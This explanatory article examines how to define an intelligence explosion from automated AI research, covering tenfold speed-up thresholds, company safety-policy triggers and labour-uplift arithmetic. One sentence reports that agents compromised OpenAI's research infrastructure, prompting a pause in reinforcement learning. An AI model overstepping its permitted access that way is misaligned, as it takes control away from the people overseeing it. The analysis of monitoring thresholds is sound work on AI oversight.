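# Defining an intelligence explosion as a tenfold speed-up in AI R&amp;D, and whether Amdahl's law limits it

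## How AI research is done and how it could speed itself up

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems: ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, and a system that helps build its successor may make it arrive sooner. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress from this kind of feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as achieving in months or less advances that would otherwise take years.

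The leading AI systems are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the model predicts an enormous amount of text piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems, often by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Running the trained model is called inference. A model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act over many steps, such as editing files, running programs, reading the results and trying again. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which companies get from large numbers of specialised chips.

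### One idea on its way to a released model

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn more if its training text contained fewer badly written web pages. Someone must build a filter to remove those pages, test it, and get it used for the company's next model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks involved in this kind of work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

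The proposal takes mainly human labour, because someone has to choose among ideas that compete for the same staff and chips. AI systems can suggest ideas too, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, reports that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Models do better at smaller choices within a project, especially where the researcher's own choice was weak. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 moments at which a researcher took a detour in an investigation. Versions of Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, won 64% of the comparisons. On 127 other moments, where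 the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20%.

The next step is to write code for the filter, the program that trains a test model on the filtered text, and the evaluations that test whether the model improved. AI labour is the main input. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers increasingly say what the code should do and check the result. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck, a step that stays slow and so limits the whole process. AI labour also uses compute, because every agent runs on chips. The filter needs data in the form of raw web pages, with some examples of good and bad ones.

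The researcher then trains two small models that differ only in their text, one with the filter and one without, and compares their scores. This uses experiment compute, the part of a company's compute that goes into testing research ideas. It also takes time, because the researcher has to wait for the runs to produce results. Agents can start and monitor such runs, and sometimes design them. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one a team could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models. The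 filter could fail in the same way. Small experiments use little compute, but a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one.

Analysis takes human and AI labour. It involves checking whether the difference between the two models is larger than chance would produce, and whether the filter has thrown out something useful, such as informal speech. If the results are encouraging, the researcher needs more compute for a larger test, and the idea goes through building, running and analysis again. Even an idea that fails at this point has used labour and compute.

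A filter that passes its tests goes into a core training run with other improvements that have passed theirs. The run takes months and uses a huge amount of compute and the full stock of training data. Staff and agents have to keep it working throughout. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting after another and isolated the cause in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days. OpenAI says that a failure at any step of the whole sequence can constrain the rest.

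*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The other 90% went into training that did not directly shape any public product, so most of the compute was used to find out what to do. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models.

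Before release, the model still needs post-training and evaluation, including tests for dangerous behaviour, and people decide whether to release it. Developers can also delay this stage deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward part of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

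OpenAI has also measured how much agent and human labour its research organisation uses. In mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, not results, so it does not show that agents did three quarters of the research. Over the preceding six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

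### Software progress, compute growth and effective compute

The filter is a small example of software progress, which is improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gives better AI from the same compute. A company can also get a better model with hardly any new ideas by training it with more compute and text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could hold a conversation and write working code, was essentially a scaled-up version of GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent. Overall AI progress is the growth in capability from both sources.

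Researchers combine training compute and the efficiency gain from better software into one measure, effective compute, by multiplying them. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 unit of compute. A year later it can afford 4 units, and better filters and algorithms let a model reach any given level of capability with a third as much compute.

| Case | Training compute | Efficiency gain | Effective compute |
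|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better software only | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| More compute only | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 12 |

With both changes, the company gets a model as capable as one trained with the old software on 12 units of compute. Software progress accounts for a factor of 3 and compute growth for a factor of 4.

These factors are rates of progress, not speed-ups. If efficiency triples every year, software progress is fast but steady. It speeds up only when the next tripling takes less than a year.

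The actual rate of algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, by one standard measure of how well it predicts text, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% credible interval from 2 to 50. Both figures can be right, because the first covers only matching a single old model and the second covers progress across the whole of training. Algorithms have clearly improved, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad multiple-choice exam, although the two models used about the same amount of training compute. For compute, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about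 3.3-fold a year.

Much of this software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. One way to improve data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute.

The table also treats the efficiency gain as a fixed number, although some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10^16. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore depend on compute growth, and would slow down if companies stopped adding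 chips.

Other gains hardly show up in effective compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates efficiency improvements, which let a system do the same things with less compute, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or do the same things better. Nobody has a good way to measure, for example, how much progress OpenAI made when it created ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations and giving it a convenient interface.

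### The feedback loop

Long before any machine could help with research, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow. In the best-known version of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and, Good wrote, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*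 quotes the full passage).

The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better one might take a long time to do so, make only a small improvement, or need something besides intelligence for the work. Cunningham and colleagues object on these grounds that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

In modern accounts, an AI system only has to be useful in AI research to start the loop, whereas Good's machine had to surpass people at everything. Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at R&D, and how this workforce produces still better systems, which enlarge it again. If agents find a better text filter, for example, the next model learns more from its training, and the agents that run on that model may find further improvements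 sooner.

Software progress can enlarge the workforce in two ways. More capable models can do work that earlier models could not, and models that need less compute to run let a company run more copies on the chips it has. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI R&D, at running costs like today's, a single leading company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate covers only the size of the workforce, and these researchers would still have to share the company's compute for experiments.

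Chip design has long involved this kind of feedback, since engineers design new chips with tools that run on earlier ones. AI may differ in how much of its developers' work it takes over. The loop still depends on people, who at OpenAI set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Writers often call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some use the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others use it only for AI that improves itself without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR (2026) abandons the phrase as a technical term and instead asks how strong the feedback is, meaning how much a given rise in one model's capabilities raises those of the next generation. Feedback can exist but be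 too weak to change the pace of progress noticeably.

Improvements in software can feed back into AI research much faster than improvements in hardware. Because a model is a file, a company can copy a better one to all its chips and have its agents run on it almost at once. A better filter can go into the next experiment the same day. Some improvements, such as new tools or further post-training, even raise the abilities of an existing model without training a new one from scratch. A better chip design does not help until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them, which usually takes years. There is also a financial loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips, but factories have to make those chips too.

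For this reason, much of the debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI improving software without extra hardware. Forethought holds the amount of hardware fixed to see whether software alone could sustain the loop. This assumption leaves out one source of progress, since real companies would keep buying chips. It also makes the obstacles easier to see, because better code does not by itself give a company more chips to test the next idea.

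How much faster must AI research go to count as an intelligence explosion? If agents can write the filter in an afternoon, what could still keep research from reaching that speed?

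## Choosing the threshold: tenfold, some other factor, or no limit

Writers agree that AI progress would become much faster in an intelligence explosion, but they define the threshold differently, so the same events can count as an explosion under one definition and not another. Some reserve the term for growth that would, mathematically, become infinite by a certain date. Others mean acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or people. A third group requires progress to speed up by a set factor, such as two, five or ten.

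### Growth that would reach infinity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the simplest equation for a feedback loop. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. (Ord calls this exponent r, but other papers use r for a different quantity.) If p is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total.

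If p = 2 and k is set so that the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the second takes 6 months, because A then rises four times as fast but has only twice as far to go. The next doublings take 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. Since 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24, capability passes every finite level before the end of month 24. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. In the example, the eleventh doubling would take less than nine hours and the twenty-first about 30 seconds, whereas a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build the generation time. Growth can approach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it stays at three months, or even three minutes, only a finite number of improvements fit into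 any period, however large each one is. Capability may also have an upper limit, in which case growth would follow the equation closely at first and later flatten into an S-shaped curve.

The equation can still describe part of a real event. Ord points out that it might fit only a short period and yet cover an enormous range of capabilities. It works less well as a definition, because it does not specify a pace and so includes growth that few people would call an explosion. With p = 1.01 and a first doubling that takes a year, capability becomes infinite after about 144 years, but the growth rate stays below ten times its starting value for the first 130.

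The definition also leaves out some growth that people probably would call an explosion. To find out whether capability reaches infinity in a finite time, Ord adds up the time it spends at each level. If f(A) is the speed of growth at level A, the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. For the equation above, with p greater than 1, this total is finite. For dA/dt = A log(A) it is infinite, so capability never reaches a singularity, but it still grows as an exponential of an exponential and eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential.

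### Acceleration that keeps itself going

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software-driven intelligence explosion by how the level of AI technology, A, would grow if compute and human labour stayed fixed. An explosion occurs if, in the long run, every 1% rise in A raises its growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, by at least some fixed percentage. If that percentage is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 41%, so the next doubling arrives sooner.

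Tadepalli thus fixes staff as well as the hardware that Forethought holds constant, so only the feedback loop can speed up progress. The words "in the long run" exclude a temporary rise in the growth rate, such as a burst of easy gains after a new tool arrives.

In Tadepalli's model, this kind of acceleration always leads to a finite-time singularity, so the two definitions cover the same cases. In general they can differ. With Ord's A log(A), the growth rate rises forever, but it fails Tadepalli's long-run condition because each doubling of A adds the same amount to the growth rate, so the percentage increase keeps shrinking.

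This definition also excludes a permanent jump to a new constant speed, even if automation made AI progress ten times faster and the world got a decade of progress every year. On the other hand, a self-sustaining loop can begin at a speed that hardly anyone notices.

Nobody can observe this kind of explosion directly, because no leading company will hold its chips and staff constant to test for it. Researchers have to use a model and past data to infer whether it would happen, as Tadepalli does. The definition is useful for asking whether acceleration will continue, but measuring how fast AI research is going now requires a different one.

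### A speed-up by a stated factor

A threshold definition compares the present rate of progress with the rate in a baseline period. The factor converts directly into time:

| Speed-up factor | Time to make one baseline year of progress | Progress in one calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 5 | about 10 weeks | 5 years |
| 10 | about 5 weeks | 10 years |
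| 60 | about 6 days | 60 years |

A tenfold speed-up is not a standard definition of an intelligence explosion. Good gave no number in 1965, and writers who mention a factor of ten mostly use it to describe what they expect. The closest to a tenfold definition is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner describes an intelligence explosion in which millions of such systems fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and calls this a 10x acceleration.

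Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were multiplying effective compute by about three every year, or by ten every two years. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of this progress into one, multiplying effective compute by 100,000. That is about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

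Aschenbrenner gives tenfold as a conservative forecast, not as the minimum for an explosion. He argues that the one-time increase from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would probably outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas for a good while, but that the speed-up could not sustain itself indefinitely. Such an episode would pass a tenfold threshold but fail Tadepalli's test.

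*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also describes a tenfold speed-up, but in technology generally, including medicine, weapons and energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of progress in a decade. Much of this progress depends on slow or expensive physical experiments, and they expect drug development, for example, to speed up less than mathematics. AI research could therefore be moving ten times faster while most other technology was not.

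Chan and colleagues don't specify a factor. Their phrase, years of advances in months or less, covers both two years of progress in eleven months, a speed-up of just over two, and ten years in two months, a speed-up of 60. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* similarly describes many years of progress at the current rate taking only months. Such wording conveys the scale of the event, but two people who accept it could look at the same company and disagree on whether an explosion had begun.

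### What the AI companies have written down

AI companies have had to be more precise, because they state in their safety policies what they will do when their models reach certain capability levels. Each of the three policies below includes a level for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, though none defines an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways of meeting its threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", is met if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest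 rate it has seen over at least three model generations.

Anthropic also requires it to be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Its threshold therefore combines a speed-up factor with a judgement about whether the feedback loop will keep strengthening.

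In Anthropic's example of what doubling means, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold rate would multiply effective compute by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, in a year.

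An earlier version of the wording described compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers noticed that this could refer either to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) explained in its changelog that it meant capabilities. The two can differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that doubling overall AI progress at Anthropic would take a labour uplift of about tenfold. If so, "twofold" and "tenfold" could both correctly describe the same company at the same time, depending on whether progress or labour is measured.

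OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher threshold with a more drastic consequence. If a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must continue "sustainably for several months".

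Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't specify a speed-up factor. It defines two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The second level requires a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable cost.

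| Source | What goes faster | Factor | How long | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Algorithmic progress | 10 | Up to a year | Nothing; it is a forecast |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology in general | 10 | About a decade | Nothing; it is a forecast |
| Chan and colleagues | AI progress | Open | Not stated | Nothing automatic |
| Anthropic | Aggregate AI capabilities | 2 | Not stated | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, external review |
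| OpenAI | Generational model improvements | 5 | Several months | A halt until safeguards are ready |
| Google | AI progress | No number | Not stated | Tighter security and a safety case before wide use |

### Is ten an arbitrary number?

The main advantage of a threshold is that people can check it against events. Someone with a baseline and a measure of progress can work out the speed-up without settling whether the loop will sustain itself. A company or government can also decide in advance what to do when progress reaches a given speed. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the pace of progress and the extent of automation so that governments can detect an explosion as it starts. A finite-time singularity cannot trigger a decision, because nobody ever observes one.

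One objection to the tenfold threshold is that it is arbitrary. A ninefold speed-up would be nearly as disruptive, and the factors of two, five and ten in the table show that there is no agreed way to derive the number. Ten may appeal partly because "a decade in a year" is easy to say.

This is true, but a rule that triggers action needs a line somewhere, and the best reasons for putting it in a particular place come from things that do not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours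 would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if technology alone sped up, it would be as if people had lived through the actual century awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

The same reasoning can produce a number. Suppose a government needs three months to examine a new AI system and put a rule into force, and thinks it can cope with up to six months' worth of AI progress in that time. Its threshold should be a factor of two. If it could cope with 30 months' worth, the threshold would be ten. A government that could act in one month and cope with six months' worth would choose six. The right factor depends on who has to respond and how quickly they can do it. Ten is a reasonable threshold for calling something an explosion, because few institutions could absorb a decade of change in a year, but for the same reason it is too high a threshold for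 beginning to prepare.

A more serious difficulty is that a precise number does not guarantee a precise measurement. The blog post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare releases, or said how many months "several" means. The post proposes a halt when AI systems reach a time horizon of two months. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. An outside body could test this more easily than OpenAI's criterion, but it measures what a model can do, and a model could reach a two-month horizon through steady progress without any speed-up.

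Anthropic's twofold threshold has the same problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies in the middle of that range. A tenfold threshold would be easier to judge at present because the estimate is far below it.

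### How long the speed must last

A factor alone does not define an explosion, as two invented cases show. In both, compute and human labour stay fixed.

In the first case, a company's agents work through a backlog of promising ideas that nobody had had time to test. Progress runs at ten times the baseline rate for two months, then returns to baseline when the backlog is empty.

In the second case, AI progress is only three times as fast as the baseline, but the loop sustains itself. Each time the company makes two baseline years of progress, its speed doubles. The first two years' worth takes 8 months at threefold speed, the next takes 4 months at sixfold, and the one after that takes 2 months at twelvefold.

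| Calendar time since the start | Burst: total progress | Loop: total progress | Loop: speed from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 6 months | 3 times |
| 8 months | 26 months | 24 months | 6 times |
| 12 months | 30 months | 48 months | 12 times |
| 14 months | 32 months | 72 months | 24 times |

Under a tenfold threshold with no minimum duration, the burst counts as an explosion on its first day, but the loop doesn't count until month 12. The loop's steps last 8, 4, 2, 1 months and so on, which add up to 16, so by month 12 it is already three quarters of the way to the date at which the arithmetic breaks down. Under Tadepalli's definition, the loop counts from the beginning, even at threefold speed, for as long as the pattern continues, and the burst never counts.

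Adding a minimum duration, such as three months at tenfold or above, corrects the first mistake because the burst no longer qualifies. But the faster progress is, the more of it happens during the wait. The loop passes tenfold in month 12 but wouldn't qualify until month 15, after another four years' worth of progress. OpenAI's rule has a milder version of this trade-off. If "several months" means three, at least 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace will happen before the rule applies, and if it means six, at least 30.

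A long duration therefore suits a definition of the event itself, where the aim is to avoid mistaking a burst for an explosion. Precautions have to start sooner, either at a lower factor or based on a forecast. Anthropic's threshold allows for a forecast with the words "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

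A workable tenfold definition of the event itself would require progress at ten times the baseline rate or more for at least six months, equivalent to at least five years of progress at the baseline rate. Six months is also a convention, but if training runs take about three months, a period of roughly that length gives a company time to train a new model and then use it in research. If progress is still ten times as fast after that, the speed-up has outlasted the model that started it.

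## Deciding what must go ten times faster, and compared with what

Requiring progress at ten times the baseline rate for six months doesn't specify which kind of progress or which baseline. "Ten times faster" can describe a single task, researchers' labour, software progress or overall AI progress. A company can speed up a task, or even its researchers' labour, tenfold while overall progress speeds up far less.

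If an engineer needs ten hours to write the filter for badly written web pages and an agent writes it in one, that task has become ten times faster. Labour uplift covers everything researchers do. It is how many times faster they would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve with it. Software progress is ten times faster when efficiency gains that used to take ten months take one. Overall AI progress also includes gains from growing compute, so it is ten times faster only when capability from all sources rises at ten times the old rate.

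Making one research task much faster can speed up the research as a whole by far less. In *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine AI that makes coding in AI research about 100 times faster. They guess that software progress would speed up only fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

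### Faster researchers and more researchers

AI can add research labour by making each researcher faster or by doing the work of additional researchers. Ryan Greenblatt separates the two in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He asks what a company would accept in exchange for its AI tools. If it would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, its "serial labour acceleration" is four. The extra speed applies to meetings, reading and thinking as well as to coding. Labour uplift means this serial acceleration. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

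If the company would instead be just as happy with no AI and four times as many staff, equally skilled and familiar with its work, its "parallel labour acceleration" is four. This is worth much less than having the same staff work four times faster, because larger teams spend more time coordinating and sometimes duplicate each other's work, and some tasks have to be done in order, such as running an experiment before analysing it.

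Economists often represent the loss with an exponent, λ, between 0 and 1, so that effective labour equals the number of workers raised to the power λ. A Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses this method. If λ were 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many researchers to match a tenfold gain in speed. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has.

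The number of AI workers therefore doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Even if a company that employs thousands of researchers could run the AI equivalent of millions, as Chan and colleagues estimate, its research would not necessarily go a thousand times faster.

### AI 2027's progress multiplier

The best-known measure for software progress is the AI R&D progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks a company would need, without help from AI systems from after 2024, to make the software progress it makes in one week with them. If a week's progress with these systems would take five weeks without them, the multiplier is 5. In both cases, the company's compute must stay almost constant, increasing by perhaps 1%.

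The company without AI may still study AI systems in experiments and use them to generate training data, because Kokotajlo and Lifland want the multiplier to count only improvements in research work itself. Better training data from newer models therefore does not raise the multiplier. In the comments under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecast's authors was unsure whether this was the right choice.

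Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that the company without AI has the staff it would have had if past hiring trends had continued. If they instead used the actual staff of the company with AI, that company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers whom AI had replaced, even if its AI had not improved.

The multiplier also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose the multiplier is 10, but the easy ideas have already been found, so researchers without AI would now need three years for an efficiency gain that took them one year in 2024. With AI, the gain takes 3.6 months, which is ten times faster than researchers could manage without AI now, but only about 3.3 times faster than in 2024. A multiplier of ten therefore does not guarantee that progress is ten times faster than in past years.

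### From doubled progress back to labour

In November 2026, Cotra worked out how much AI must help researchers before overall progress doubles. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

The calculation starts with effective compute. Because this is the product of training compute and software efficiency, the growth rates of the two add (on a logarithmic scale). So if software supplied a share w of progress in the baseline period, and software progress then becomes s times as fast while compute grows as before:

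overall speed-up = w × s + (1 − w)

For the overall speed-up to be 2, s must exceed 2, because compute is still growing at its old pace. s must be 3 if software supplied half of baseline progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra also arrives at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The next step is from software progress to labour. Researchers need experiment compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. She combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

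software speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.5 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.5

Labour and experiment compute are both measured against what the company would have had on its old trend. Doubling both would double the pace of software progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by only about 41%, because the faster researchers share the same chips. If experiment compute stays on trend, the labour multiplier must be the square of the software speed-up, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the trend level of labour.

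Cotra then allows for diminishing returns, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger uplift to hold progress at double speed. Cotra guesses that after several months at that speed, the necessary uplift is about 10.

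Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This agreement is weak support, because the calculation rests on several rough guesses and the staff's figure is also a guess. Greenblatt of Redwood Research does a similar calculation with slightly different numbers, assuming that software supplies two thirds of progress and raising labour to the power 0.55 instead of 0.5. Doubling overall progress then takes a labour uplift of about 5.3, before allowing for diminishing returns.

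### What tenfold overall progress would take

The same method gives a rough idea of what a tenfold speed-up would require. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Software and compute each supplied half of progress in the baseline period.
- Compute for training and for experiments keeps growing at its baseline rate.
- Software progress rises with the square root of labour uplift.
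- Ideas do not become harder to find any faster than they did in the baseline period.

The first two assumptions give 0.5 × s + 0.5 = 10, so software progress has to be 19 times as fast. Under the third, that requires a labour uplift of 19², or about 360. Doubling overall progress requires an uplift of only 9, so a speed-up five times as large takes about 40 times the labour uplift.

| What is ten times faster | Labour uplift | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
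|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' labour | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Software progress | 100 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Overall AI progress | 361 | 19 | 10 |

A single task has no row because its effect depends on how much of the work it makes up and whether other work has to wait for it.

The square root is the assumption that matters most. Redwood Research treats powers of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too. Changing only this number, with the power on compute adjusted so that the two still add up to 1, gives:

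| Power on labour | Labour uplift to double overall progress | Labour uplift for tenfold overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 39 | about 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 361 |
| 0.7 | about 5 | about 67 |

Greenblatt offers the formula for increases of less than about 30-fold and expects that it might look quite different for much larger ones. Every figure in the last column is above that range. If a shortage of experiment compute limits research more than the formula implies, even 18,000 might not be enough. Still, the table shows that a tenfold labour uplift is far too small to produce tenfold AI progress unless labour matters much more than these authors think.

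### Which years, and how much compute

The same pace of progress gives a different speed-up factor when it is compared with a different baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

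METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz, so nearly all of it falls after that acceleration. If Anthropic followed the same path as the leading models, twice its baseline rate would be almost four times the rate before the acceleration. A tenfold speed-up over the earlier rate would be about a fivefold speed-up over the baseline.

If the baseline is early, the measured speed-up includes gains from new training methods that AI did not discover. A late baseline understates AI's effect, because AI was already helping researchers by 2025. Comparing the company's progress with what it could do now without AI avoids both problems, but nobody can observe what it could do without AI.

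The software speed-up required also depends on whether compute keeps growing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute constant and assumes that software supplied half of past progress. To fit three years of overall progress into one, software then has to make six years' worth of its usual progress. If compute kept growing as before, five years' worth would be enough. To double overall progress, software has to go four times as fast with constant compute and three times as fast with growing compute, which by the square-root rule means a labour uplift of 16 or 9. For a tenfold speed-up, growth in compute makes little difference, since software has to go 20 times as fast without it and 19 times as fast with it.

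If a company doubled the growth rate of its training compute and nothing else changed, the same formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.5 with no contribution from AI. METR is confident that faster compute growth does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

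### The yardstick: the dispute over perplexity

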